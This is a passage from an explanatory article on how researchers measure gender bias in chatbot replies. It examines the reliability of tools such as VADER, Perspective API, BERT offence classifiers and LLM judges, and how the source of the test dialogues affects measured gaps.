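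A classifier then estimated how strongly each reply displayed each of 217 conversational styles, including sympathetic, envious, curious and hateful. The researchers had considered VADER, the sentiment tool that Liu and colleagues used, but found a single scale from negative to positive too coarse. Before scoring, they replaced any descriptor repeated in the reply with "left-handed", so that the scores would reflect the reply's tone and not the identity term. This precaution is relevant to measurement invariance.

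Their main measure is the variance in style between descriptors:

bias = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_s Var_d(p_tds)

Here p_tds is the average probability of style s in replies to descriptor d in template t, and T is the number of templates. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each template and style, take the variance of that average across all descriptors.
2. Add up the variances for the 217 styles.
3. Average the totals over the templates.

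If half of the descriptors drew a sympathetic style with probability 10% and the other half with probability 30%, sympathy alone would add 0.01 to the score, or 10 thousandths, the unit the paper uses. The larger version of BlenderBot 2.0 scored 8.9 thousandths in total, of which three closely related sympathy styles contributed 2.8. For the smaller version, sympathy contributed 4.1 of 7.5.

The larger model scored 7.5 in the category "gender and sex", the sixth-highest score among the 13 categories, compared with 9.6 for ability. The category includes many terms besides those for women and men, such as "butch", "nonbinary", "intersex" and "trans masculine", so a high score could come entirely from differences among those terms.

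Made-up words such as "blicket", included as a baseline, scored 5.5. Chance also accounts for part of any score. The researchers generated at least 240,000 replies per model, which could mean as few as about 15 for each combination of descriptor and template, and averages over so few replies vary even when there is no real difference between the descriptors. The gender score is therefore less striking than it looks when compared with zero.

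The kind of reply is more informative than the total. Smith and colleagues found that gender and sex terms generally drew more curiosity and confusion than other descriptors, whether the terms were rare or common in the training data. When one user came out as non-binary, the chatbot replied, "That's cool. I'm not sure what that means", and added a supportive remark. The reply is friendly, but it implies that the user's identity needs explaining.

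Researchers could also use HolisticBias to compare women and men directly, since its nouns include "mom" and "dad", "wife" and "husband", and "sister" and "brother". Smith and colleagues instead break down their style results by descriptor and category. Their findings show that replies vary with how people describe themselves, but not whether "I'm a Deaf mom" gets more pity than "I'm a Deaf dad".

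### The same request under a different name

In October 2024 OpenAI published a study of "first-person fairness", its term for fairness toward the person using the chatbot. The study focused on the user's gender and used real requests to ChatGPT, which can store a user's name and draw on it in later conversations. The researchers replayed the requests, changing only the stored name. Some names were more common among women and others among men.

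The study covered 66 tasks in nine domains, six language models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*. A second language model, often called an LLM judge, compared the replies to identify harmful stereotypes and broader differences in content or style. The researchers also compared the quality of the replies. The judge's ratings matched human ratings closely for gender, but less closely for some kinds of racial bias.

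When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT took the letters to mean early childhood education for a user called Jessica and electrical and computer engineering for one called William. Each reply is polite and reasonable on its own, so without comparing the two, Jessica would have no way of knowing that William got something different.

The study found no significant difference in the quality of replies to women's and men's names. Differences that reflected a harmful gender stereotype appeared in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs. Bias was 3 to 12 times as large in versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards replies people or other models rate highly. This suggests that reinforcement learning removed much of the bias.

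These results cover only stereotypes and quality, so they do not establish that ChatGPT was equally warm or patient with women and men, and the study did detect subtle but systematic differences in its replies. Keeping the request fixed isolates the effect of the name, but it cannot detect a disadvantage that arises because women and men ask different things. For example, if ChatGPT answered questions about pregnancy worse than questions about prostate trouble, women would be worse served, but swapping the names would show no difference.

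OpenAI also acknowledges that many users never share a name, that a chatbot may pick up on other information about them, and that the study covered only text, mainly in English, with common US names and two genders. The company was testing its own products, partly on private conversations that outsiders cannot replay.

OpenAI has replaced the models behind the 2024 figures, so those rates should not stand in for results on newer models. OpenAI still uses the test, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, includes a section called "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". Outside researchers have also begun to test newer models.

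The studies differ both in the woman's role and in what the researchers scored:

| Study | Who the woman is | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly the person discussed | Offence, sentiment, career and family words | Offence rate about three points higher for female-framed messages |
| Dinan and colleagues | The person discussed, the addressee or the speaker, as guessed by a classifier | Share of feminine labels in safe and offensive lines, not chatbot replies | Offensive lines were more often about women but less often addressed to them |
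| *Hi, my name is Martha* | A chatbot character with a woman's name | How well a classifier could guess the name's gender; offence | 1.4 points above chance for the largest model; 0.23% of its utterances offensive, with no split by gender |
| Smith and colleagues | The user or the people discussed, depending on the template | 217 conversational styles | More curiosity and confusion for gender and sex terms; style results not split into women and men |
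| OpenAI, 2024 | The user, identified by a stored name | Quality, harmful stereotypes and other differences | No significant quality gap; harmful gender stereotypes in under 0.1% of reply pairs |

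## Can the tools that score replies be trusted on gendered text?

Nearly all the results so far depend on ratings that programs gave the replies. A program that lacks measurement invariance can make a chatbot that answers everyone alike seem ruder about women. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee invariance, so researchers have to test for it separately.

### How VADER adds up a reply

VADER, the tool that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, is a word list with a few rules of grammar. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 entries, dropping those that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely. An entry's average rating is its valence, which is 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

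*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the exact rules for the version of VADER in NLTK, a public Python library for processing language. An invented reply, "Her job is really good, but the hours are horrible!", serves as an example.

1. The rated words are "good" (1.9) and "horrible" (−2.5).
2. "Really" is an intensifier and adds 0.293 to "good", making 2.193. A negation such as "not" would have multiplied the valence by −0.74 instead.
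3. "But" halves everything before it and multiplies everything after it by 1.5, which gives 1.10 and −3.75.
4. The sum is −2.65. The exclamation mark moves it another 0.292 away from zero, to −2.95.
5. The program divides this sum, x, by √(x² + 15). Here that is −2.95 / √(8.68 + 15), or −0.61.

The last step keeps every score between −1 and 1, but it also makes each further word add less than the one before. A reply with four words as positive as "good" scores 0.89, and one with eight scores 0.97. Today's assistants often write several paragraphs, so their scores can cluster near 1 even when the replies differ in warmth.

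On tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.88, about as well as a single person's ratings did. On sentences written by language models, Sheng, Chang and colleagues found that its scores correlated less well, at 0.74 with human sentiment labels and 0.61 with human labels for regard, their measure of how a text makes a person look. A typical failure is an insult with no emotional words. When they tried two popular sentiment tools on "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", both rated it neutral.

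Changing "he" to "she" in a finished text alters VADER's score only if its word list rates the two words differently, which anyone can check. VADER is less reliable on slang, because if the list contains an insult used mainly for women but lacks an equally nasty one for men, similar replies will get different scores.

### What the 0.8 cutoff leaves out

Liu and colleagues counted a reply as positive above 0.8 and as negative below −0.8. To find the sum of valences that a cutoff c requires, solve c = x / √(x² + 15) for x:

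x = c√15 / √(1 − c²)

For c = 0.8 this gives 0.8 × 3.873 / 0.6 = 5.16. No single word can reach 5.16, since the highest possible rating is 4, which alone gives a score of 0.72. A reply must contain several emotional words, or one strong word with a lot of emphasis. Even "it was VERY GREAT!", with a bonus for each capitalised word, comes to 5.15, just below 5.16.

Hutto and Gilbert used cutoffs of 0.05 and −0.05 when they reported VADER's accuracy, and some later studies use 0.5 and −0.5. The choice changes which replies count as positive:

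| Cutoff | Sum needed | "good" alone (0.44) | "great" alone (0.62) | "good" and "great" (0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | positive | positive | positive |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | not counted | positive | positive |
| 0.8 | 5.16 | not counted | not counted | not counted |

With the cutoff at 0.8, more than 96% of the generative chatbot's replies and about 87% of the retrieval chatbot's counted as neither positive nor negative. Liu and colleagues meant the cutoff to guard against errors on short replies, but it mostly removes those replies from the count without making the tool more accurate on them, because they have too few words to reach the required raw score of 5.16. If replies about women were longer or more emphatic, they would count as positive or negative more often, even if they were no warmer or colder per sentence.

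The cutoff probably excludes the paper's own opening example of a negative reply, "She cute but she is also kinda evil." Suppose all ten raters had given "evil" the lowest rating, −4. "Kinda" softens that to −3.71, and "but" strengthens it to −5.56. Half the valence of "cute" is then added, so the total passes −5.16 only if "cute" has a valence below 0.8. "Okay" has a valence of 0.9, so "cute" is almost certainly too positive for the reply to have counted as negative in the paper's results.

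### Classifiers trained on labelled text

The offence rates came from a neural network that Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) described in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and added a final layer that outputs "offensive" or "safe". They then trained the whole network on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of which were offensive.

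Paid workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier labelled safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages and asked for more, over three rounds of 1,000 messages each. They told the workers that "offensive" meant not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. For every offensive message, they added nine safe lines from polite chat between strangers discussing their interests.

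The researchers report accuracy as an F1 score for the offensive class. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive texts that the classifier flags. The Wikipedia-only version scored 83% on Wikipedia comments but 68% on a test of ordinary insults that workers wrote on request. After three rounds of retraining, the classifier scored 78% on the Wikipedia comments, 84% on the ordinary insults and 68% on the messages designed to evade detection. Liu and colleagues describe their classifier as specialised for dialogue, which doesn't identify the version they used.

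The classifier tends to miss insults without rude words. Workers fooled it with negation and with figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass". It could also flag harmless Twitter-style replies as offensive, because its safe examples came from Wikipedia editors discussing articles and strangers comparing hobbies, not from Twitter. A friend's "holy shit, good for her" looks little like those examples, and it might even count as offensive under the definition the workers received.

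Dinan, Humeau and colleagues found that whether a message is offensive depends heavily on the preceding conversation. "Yes, they all are" is harmless by itself but offensive in answer to a claim that women are stupid. A classifier that receives only the reply will score it the same in both cases.

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines how the service works and how researchers have used it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the labelling instructions for its training data treated either condition as enough. The multilingual service was trained on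 about 38 million records in 18 languages, but Jigsaw did not document who labelled them.

Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scale to an artificial set of texts, half of them toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Researchers pick their own threshold for calling a text toxic. The service also scores only the first 501 characters. In a 300-word reply, roughly 1,800 characters, a patronising remark in the last paragraph has no effect on the score.

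No single accuracy figure covers all of Perspective's uses. Its best F1 at any threshold for detecting political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was 0.33. Its best-known error involves words for identities. In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers reported that it scored the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the word "gay".

Jigsaw also changed the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A study that scored replies about men one month and replies about women several months later could find a gap caused entirely by an update.

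Sheng, Chang and colleagues designed their regard classifier to target disrespect more directly. They had language models complete phrases such as "The woman worked as", then replaced the words for the person with "XYZ" so that the three people labelling each completion would not be influenced by their opinions about women or men. They then trained BERT to predict whether a text expresses positive, neutral or negative regard for XYZ.

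The masking also helps with measurement invariance, since the classifier cannot learn to associate "woman" with low regard. But the masking is incomplete, because a pronoun such as "her" in "her friend was happy" still reveals the gender.

The dataset is also small, with 212 texts for training, 60 for tuning and 30 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was about 78%, but with 30 test texts the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. All the texts were completions of sentences about a named group, so the classifier is likely to miss condescension in chat replies that don't take that form, such as "How sweet of them to let her have a go".

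### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training data of its own. The researcher writes a prompt that names the construct, lists the permitted labels and includes the text to be rated. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models to say whether a text was hate speech and to give a confidence score and a short reason. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the answers as repeatable as possible.

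The four models did well overall on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one feature of hate speech. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts, was between 95% and 97%. But judges can do much worse on subtle material.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 470 news extracts and Reddit posts, 87 of which experts had labelled as stigmatising. With only a basic instruction, GPT-5.5 found 86% of the stigmatising texts (recall), but only 28% of the texts it flagged were stigmatising (precision). That means it wrongly flagged about 192 of the 383 other texts, or half. Adding a definition to the prompt raised precision to 34% but lowered recall to 72%. Judges generally flagged too much unless the prompt included explicit rules for difficult cases.

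Human experts also found this task hard, agreeing on whether a text was stigmatising only 66% of the time before they discussed their differences. Baes and colleagues found that tools for sentiment, toxicity and hate speech captured stigma poorly. Like disrespect toward women, stigma can take the form of pity or condescension. A judge asked to assess "disrespect" may apply a broader or narrower meaning than the researcher intended.

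### Tests that change only the identity

Researchers can check a scoring tool for unequal error by running a word-swap test on the tool itself, using two sentences that differ only in their gendered words. If the sentences are equally negative or offensive, any difference between their scores is the tool's error.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used this method on 219 systems from a research competition. The systems had to rate the intensity of an emotion or of the overall sentiment. The test sentences came from their Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 simple sentences. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of sentiment analysis, describes its templates, such as "<Person> feels angry", where <Person> is replaced by one of 60 names or phrases, including 20 female and 20 male first names.

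More than 75% of the systems tended to score one gender or one race higher, and race bias was more common than gender bias. Which group scored higher could depend on the emotion. The average difference was mostly under 3% of the scale, though it reached 34% in some systems. Most of these tools would not score a kind reply as cruel because of this bias. But if a study reports a sentiment gap of one or two hundredths between replies about women and men, that gap is no larger than the error of many such tools.

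Early research showed that merely mentioning a group, as in "I am a gay man", could raise an offence classifier's score. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, report that a classifier trained on an existing dataset flagged "You are a good woman" as sexist. They attribute such errors to unbalanced training data. If "woman" appears mostly in sexist tweets, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of sexism.

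An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this problem. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) explains that the test examples usually come from the same biased collection as the training examples, so the shortcut works on them too. Park and colleagues reduced the gender bias by 90% to 98% with three methods: word representations adjusted to remove gender bias, extra training examples with the genders swapped, and training on a larger dataset. The size of the reduction suggests that the bias came largely from the data and that developers can remove much of it.

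Other classifiers have shown only a slight gender difference. In *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, Marcé and Poliak (2022) took 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive, and put a phrase such as "Vanessa tweeted" or "Matthew tweeted" in front of each. They used 212 names and pronouns, which made 182,320 texts, and tested three classifiers they had trained on other tweets. All three flagged texts with male names as offensive more often, by 0.35 to 0.49 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for two of them, including the one based on BERT.

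The BERT classifier's published results also show that it wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless tweets with a male name and 9.4% of those with a female name. It caught 70.3% of the offensive tweets with a male name and 69.4% of those with a female name. In both cases, it flagged tweets with male names slightly more often. But the added name identifies the author, so the experiment mainly tests whether a classifier rates tweets as more offensive when a man wrote them. It provides little evidence about how classifiers score replies that discuss a woman.

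Wang and Song tested the more relevant case, text about members of a group. They used 421 HateCheck templates, each with a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. 325 of the templates are hateful whichever group they mention, and 96 are harmless. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for women, then averaged the results. A positive figure means a model made more errors on sentences about women than on otherwise identical sentences about the other groups.

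Two of the four models missed noticeably more hate against women than against other groups. Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates about women, or 9.2%, compared with about 0.9% on average for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful statements about women.

The stated reasons suggest how the standard shifted. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as hostility toward a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its answer, but the label changed regardless. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced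 the excess only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

Apparent differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared the same sentences across groups. For example, GLM seemed to wrongly flag harmless texts about Black people especially often, but 8 of its 13 errors on these texts involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. The comparison is imprecise because it uses just 96 harmless templates. GLM's remaining excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

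HateCheck has no versions about men, so the study shows a lack of invariance between women and other targets of hate, not between women and men. Classifying a remark as hate speech also requires deciding whether it attacks a group, whereas "I really can't stand women like you" is offensive even if it is purely personal. The same models might show a smaller difference if they were prompted to judge offensiveness instead. Until someone tests this, a researcher who uses one of them to compare replies about women and men cannot assume that it applies the same standard to both.

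### How unequal errors create a gap

The tests found errors in both directions. False alarms triggered by words for women make a chatbot look worse about women than it is, while missed abuse makes it look better. To calculate the effect on an offence rate, let π be the share of replies that really are offensive, s the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

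measured offence rate = πs + (1 − π)f.

Suppose that replies to female-framed and male-framed messages are equally offensive, and that the classifier catches the same share of offensive replies in both groups. The first term is then the same for both and cancels out, leaving

measured gap = (1 − π)(f for female-framed − f for male-framed).

The generative chatbot in the first experiments had a measured gap of 3.335 percentage points. If 10% of its replies were truly offensive for both women and men, a classifier whose false-alarm rates for the two groups differed by 3.7 points (3.335 / 0.9) would produce that gap. For the retrieval chatbot's gap of 2.7 points, a difference of 3.0 points would be enough.

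The published rates also limit what the classifier's error rates could have been. The next table shows the false-alarm rates that would reproduce the generative chatbot's figures of 36.8% and 40.1% if the classifier caught 80% of the offensive replies in both groups.

| True offence rate in both groups | False alarms, male-framed | False alarms, female-framed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
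| 10% | 32.0% | 35.7% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 26.0% | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| 30% | 18.2% | 23.0% | 4.8 |
| 40% | 7.9% | 13.5% | 5.6 |

If only 10% of the replies were offensive, the classifier must have flagged about a third of the harmless ones. On Wikipedia comments, its F1 of 83% implies a false-alarm rate under 2%, assuming precision and recall were about equal. The classifier could do far worse on Twitter-style replies, but a third would still be a high rate. If 40% of the replies were offensive, the overall false-alarm rate is more believable, but the false-alarm rate for female-framed messages has to be 1.7 times the rate for male-framed ones.

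The 3.7-point difference is more than ten times the false-alarm difference in Marcé and Poliak's BERT classifier, which ran in the opposite direction. But their test concerned the gender of authors, and no published test appears to have measured the false alarms of Liu and colleagues' classifier on replies about women and men. The published gap could therefore be partly or wholly an artefact. VADER, which works quite differently, also found more strongly negative replies to female-framed messages, which is one reason to doubt that the gap is entirely an artefact.

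Errors can also hide a real gap. If both error rates are the same for the two groups, the measured gap equals the real one multiplied by (s − f), the classifier's recall minus its false-positive rate. With s at 80% and f at 32%, the measured gap would be about half the real one, so the published 3.3 points would mean a real gap of 6.9. Missed offences have less effect when offence is rare. Suppose 10% of replies in both groups were offensive, so that the real gap was zero. If a judge's recall were 8.3 points lower for replies about women, as Hy4's was for hate speech relative to other groups, the measured gap would be −0.8 points.

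### Why the replies differ, and how to check them

A word-swap test controls the words in the message but not the words in the reply. Chatbots tend to stay on the subject of the message, so replies to a message about "she" more often contain "she", "her" and "girl", as in the example about the cute laugh. The generative chatbot also used about 60% more family words after female-framed messages. Any classifier that has learned to associate such words with offensiveness will wrongly flag more replies to female-framed messages.

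Researchers could check whether the classifier errs more on text about one gender by swapping the gendered words in the replies and running it again. If labels often changed from safe to offensive when "he" became "she", but rarely from offensive to safe, that would be evidence of unequal error. People would need to read only the replies whose labels changed, to make sure that the swap had not made them more offensive.

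The researchers could estimate how much of the gap is real by hand-labelling a sample of replies. They would draw flagged replies at random from both groups, mask pronouns and neutral words for people as Sheng, Chang and colleagues did, and ask several people whether each reply is offensive. Gendered insults would have to stay visible, since they are part of the offence.

If 10% of replies to male-framed messages are offensive, about 22% of the flagged replies in that group would be truly offensive. The figure for female-framed messages would be 20% if the gap is false, and 34% if the gap is real and the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups. With 1,000 flagged replies from each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two explanations apart. A smaller sample of unflagged replies would show whether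 the classifier also misses offensive replies at different rates for the two groups.

### The closure of Perspective API and the tools still in use

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a study that used Perspective to score replies or run a new word-swap test on it.

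Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or criticise Perspective. They classified 223 of them by use: 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. To preserve some record of Perspective's output, they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new tool with Perspective on those texts, but not to score a new chatbot's replies.

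Perspective's approach to toxicity will persist in other tools after the service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. The Wikipedia comments used to train Dinan, Humeau and colleagues' classifier also come from a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. If these tools all score replies about women as more offensive, that may partly reflect their shared labels.

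Recent studies still depend on the older tools. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the output of three language models with VADER and Perspective. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used VADER and Toxic-BERT, a classifier from the developers of Detoxify, to compare texts about different groups, including women and men.

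In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu used VADER, Detoxify and the regard classifier to compare what language models wrote about women and men. They set VADER's cutoffs at 0.5 and −0.5, so a single "great" is enough for a text to count as positive, though it would not be enough under Liu and colleagues' cutoff.

Tenorio and colleagues average the absolute gaps in each comparison, which ignores whether women or men did worse. Marcuzzi and colleagues also average absolute differences between groups. Absolute differences are never negative, so chance differences and tool errors that would cancel out in a signed average raise this one. Even if a model wrote equally well about women and men, its score would usually be above zero.

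## How much depends on where the dialogues came from?

Every offence rate so far depends on three sets of text, which are the dialogues the chatbot learned from, the messages researchers tested it with, and the examples that taught the classifier what counts as offensive. The origin of each set (a social network, paid writers, templates or real chats with an assistant) can change the measured gap between women and men. Few studies change one origin while keeping the other two fixed. Liu and colleagues did so once, apparently without intending to, when they tested the same two chatbots for racial bias.

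### Messages about people and messages about anything

For the race test, they collected Twitter messages containing words from a second list and replaced standard English words with African American English ones, such as "this" with "dis" and "friend" with "homie". The chatbots and the classifier were the same as in the gender test, so the results for the standard-English versions show the effect of changing only the messages.

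| | Standard-English messages (race test) | Male-framed messages (gender test) | Female-framed messages (gender test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, offence rate | 26.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Retrieval, offence rate | 12.4% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Generative, strongly negative | 0.39% | 0.71% | 1.15% |
| Retrieval, strongly negative | 1.38% | 1.86% | 1.96% |

The generative chatbot's offence rate was 10.7 points higher for the male-framed messages than for the standard-English ones, while the gender gap was 3.3 points. For the retrieval chatbot, the figures were 8.7 and 2.7. In both cases, the choice of messages made about three times as much difference as the gender of the words in them. The exception was the generative chatbot's rate of strongly negative replies, which rose 0.32 points with the different messages and 0.44 points with the change of gender.

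The two word lists select different kinds of message. The gender list has words such as "he", "man" and "sister", so most messages in that test mention a person. The race list includes "the", "this", "no" and "yes", so almost any English tweet can qualify. For example, "the train is late again" fits only the race test. Many messages fit both tests, so the true difference between messages with and without a gendered word is probably larger than 10.7 points. If a fifth of the race-test messages contained a gendered word and drew offensive replies 36.8% of the time, the rate for the rest would be 23.4%, a difference of 13.4 points.

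One possible reason is that Twitter users who reply to a remark about somebody often judge that person, and the chatbots learned to do the same. The classifier might also react to words for people in the replies. Either way, this kind of message draws many offensive replies whichever gender it mentions, so the male-framed rate is not a neutral baseline.

The race test also varies the apparent user rather than the person being discussed, because "dis" reflects how the writer speaks. Comparing the race gaps (1.0 point for the generative chatbot and 4.0 for the retrieval chatbot) with the gender gaps therefore does not show whether these chatbots were more biased about race or about gender.

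### What a swap does to a sentence

In a word-swap test, a person wrote one version of each message and a program made the other, which is often less natural. Someone may well tweet "he's finally shaving his beard off", but hardly anyone would tweet "she's finally shaving her beard off". A chatbot trained on Twitter has few sentences like the second in its training data and may give a stock reply. That reply could be more or less offensive than usual, depending on the chatbot, so unnatural messages could make the measured gender gap larger or smaller.

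The list also pairs words that differ in how common they are, such as "manager" and "manageress", "poet" and "poetess", and "murderer" and "murderess". In each of these pairs, the male word is the ordinary term for either sex and the female word is rare and dated. "My manager hates me" therefore counts as a male-framed message even though the manager could be a woman, and few people today would write its partner, "my manageress hates me".

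How much this matters depends on the direction of the swaps, which Liu and colleagues don't state. Their formal definition suggests that they only changed male words to female ones, but searching for messages with any listed word would produce swaps in both directions. In the follow-up by Liu, Wang and colleagues, one pair of messages ends "get with her" and "get with his". The original was evidently about a girl, so at least some swaps there went from female to male.

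A simple model shows why direction matters. Let g be the effect of gender on the offence rate, and let o be the extra offence that a swapped message draws because it is odd, both in percentage points.

1. When the original message is about a man, the female version is the odd one, so the gap is g + o.
2. When the original is about a woman, the male version is the odd one, so the gap is g − o.
3. If a share m of the originals are about men, the average gap is m(g + o) + (1 − m)(g − o) = g + (2m − 1)o.

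Oddness cancels out if equal numbers of the original dialogues are about men and women, but the measured gap includes all of o if they are all about men. Twitter probably lies in between. *Queens are Powerful too* reports that about 70% of the gendered words in a set of Reddit conversations were male. If m were 0.7 and o were 3 points, a measured gap of 3.3 points would consist of 2.1 points from gender and 1.2 from oddness.

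Researchers can separate the two effects if they record which version of each message was the original and report the gap for each direction. Under this model, the average of the two gaps is g, and half the difference between them is o. For example, if the gap were 5 points for messages first written about men and 1 point for messages first written about women, gender would contribute 3 points and oddness 2.

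The calculation assumes that gender has the same effect in both groups of messages, which may be false, since people write about different things when they write about women and men. To check further, the researchers could replace a word with a rarer one of the same gender, such as "dad" with "papa", and see whether that alone changes the offence rate. They could also use a language model to estimate how likely each message is, then compare only the pairs in which both versions are about equally likely.

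Better rewriting solves part of the problem. The word list in *Queens are Powerful too* lacks "hag" and "wench", which are common in the dialogues it studies, so the researchers also paid people to rewrite character descriptions, turning a king into a queen and adjusting the rest of the text. Meta AI, the research group of Facebook's parent company, trained a model on human rewrites to change the gender, race or age in a text automatically. This kind of rewriting corrects the grammar, but the result can still be a sentence that is rare in ordinary text, such as one about a woman shaving off her beard.

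### Twitter and a film forum

The follow-up, posted in September 2020, lets us compare Twitter and a Reddit film forum as sources of dialogue. The table compares its two models, before any attempt to reduce bias, with the generative model from the first study.

| Gap (female-framed minus male-framed) | Twitter, first study | Twitter, follow-up | Reddit films, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence rate, points | +3.3 | +4.8 | +6.0 |
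| Offence gap as a share of the male-framed rate | 9% | 28% | 28% |
| Strongly positive replies, points | −0.1 | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| Strongly negative replies, points | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | −0.4 | −12 | −64 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | +13.5 | +118 | +0.4 |

The results don't clearly show that training on Reddit makes a chatbot ruder about women than training on Twitter does. The gap was 1.1 points larger for the Reddit model, about 2.4 times the standard error of that difference, but the two Twitter gaps differ from each other by more, 1.5 points. As a share of the male-framed rate, the two gaps in the follow-up are almost identical.

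The subject of the dialogues had a clearer effect on the word counts. The Reddit model used only 11 family words in its 30,000 replies to male-framed messages and 23 in its replies to female-framed ones, presumably because people on a film forum seldom discuss relatives. It used about 6,000 career words in reply to male-framed messages and 4,100 in reply to female-framed ones. But "office" is on the career list, so any reply about the box office would count, and the gap may have little to do with careers.

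The comparison between sources has other weaknesses. The Twitter model learned from about 2.6 million exchanges and the Reddit model from 500,000. Each model also answered messages from its own source, so the test messages differed along with the training dialogues. A better design would train several models on each source and give every model both sets of messages, which would separate the effect of the training dialogues from that of the test messages.

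The Twitter test may also have reused training data. The researchers held back only 20,810 exchanges in that collection from training. If all 30,000 test messages came from the same collection, as the paper's description suggests, the model had already trained on at least 9,190 of them. It would have trained on the original version of each with a real human reply, but not on the swapped version. That would add to the advantage original messages already have over swapped ones.

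### Dialogues by paid writers

*Queens are Powerful too* studies LIGHT, a set of dialogues that paid workers wrote while playing characters in a medieval fantasy world. LIGHT skews more male than the other five dialogue datasets the paper examines. Male words make up 73% of its gendered words, and 258 of the 417 characters with a stated gender are male. ConvAI2, also written by paid workers, has everyday characters instead of knights and merchants, and is almost evenly split on both measures. The imbalance in LIGHT therefore probably comes more from its medieval setting than from paying people to write dialogue.

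A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated the gender imbalance. Even where the human reply contained only female words, 78% of the gendered words in the chatbot's reply were male. After a character introduced herself as Abigail, the chatbot produced a reply in which Abigail was the king.

The researchers combined three remedies: training on swapped dialogues, collecting new dialogues with more female characters, and adding a marker for whether the model should use male words, female words, both or neither. The offence classifier flagged 10.4% of the resulting chatbot's replies, compared with 14.25% of the original chatbot's and 13.0% of the human lines.

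These rates cover all the dialogue together, so they don't show whether lines about women were more offensive than lines about men, or whether female characters received more insults. The researchers had sorted the human replies by gendered words (about 32% contained a male word and 12% a female word), so they could have reported an offence rate for each group, but the groups would have differed in topic as well as gender.

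The fall from 14.25% to 10.4% does not show that the chatbot became more respectful toward women. The new dialogues, whose writers were told to treat the genders as equal, may have been more polite in general. The new model also used fewer gendered words, which alone could lower the rate if the classifier tends to flag such words.

Dialogues can have a low offence rate and still contain obvious stereotypes. One LIGHT character is a wife who admits she "may not be the most attractive woman ever" and whose husband stays with her out of duty. Others spend their days cooking, cleaning and washing clothes. Three people checked every character description for offensive content, and none flagged these.

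The original LIGHT chatbot gave offensive replies less than half as often as Liu and colleagues' Twitter chatbot, whose rate was 37% to 40%. That difference is far larger than any gender gap in these studies, but it could have causes other than where the dialogues came from. The LIGHT chatbot was a newer type of model and had first been trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. The classifier's training text also included neither fantasy role-play nor tweets, so it may misjudge a knight's threat to a dragon more or less often than a joke between friends on Twitter.

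### Retraining on swapped dialogues

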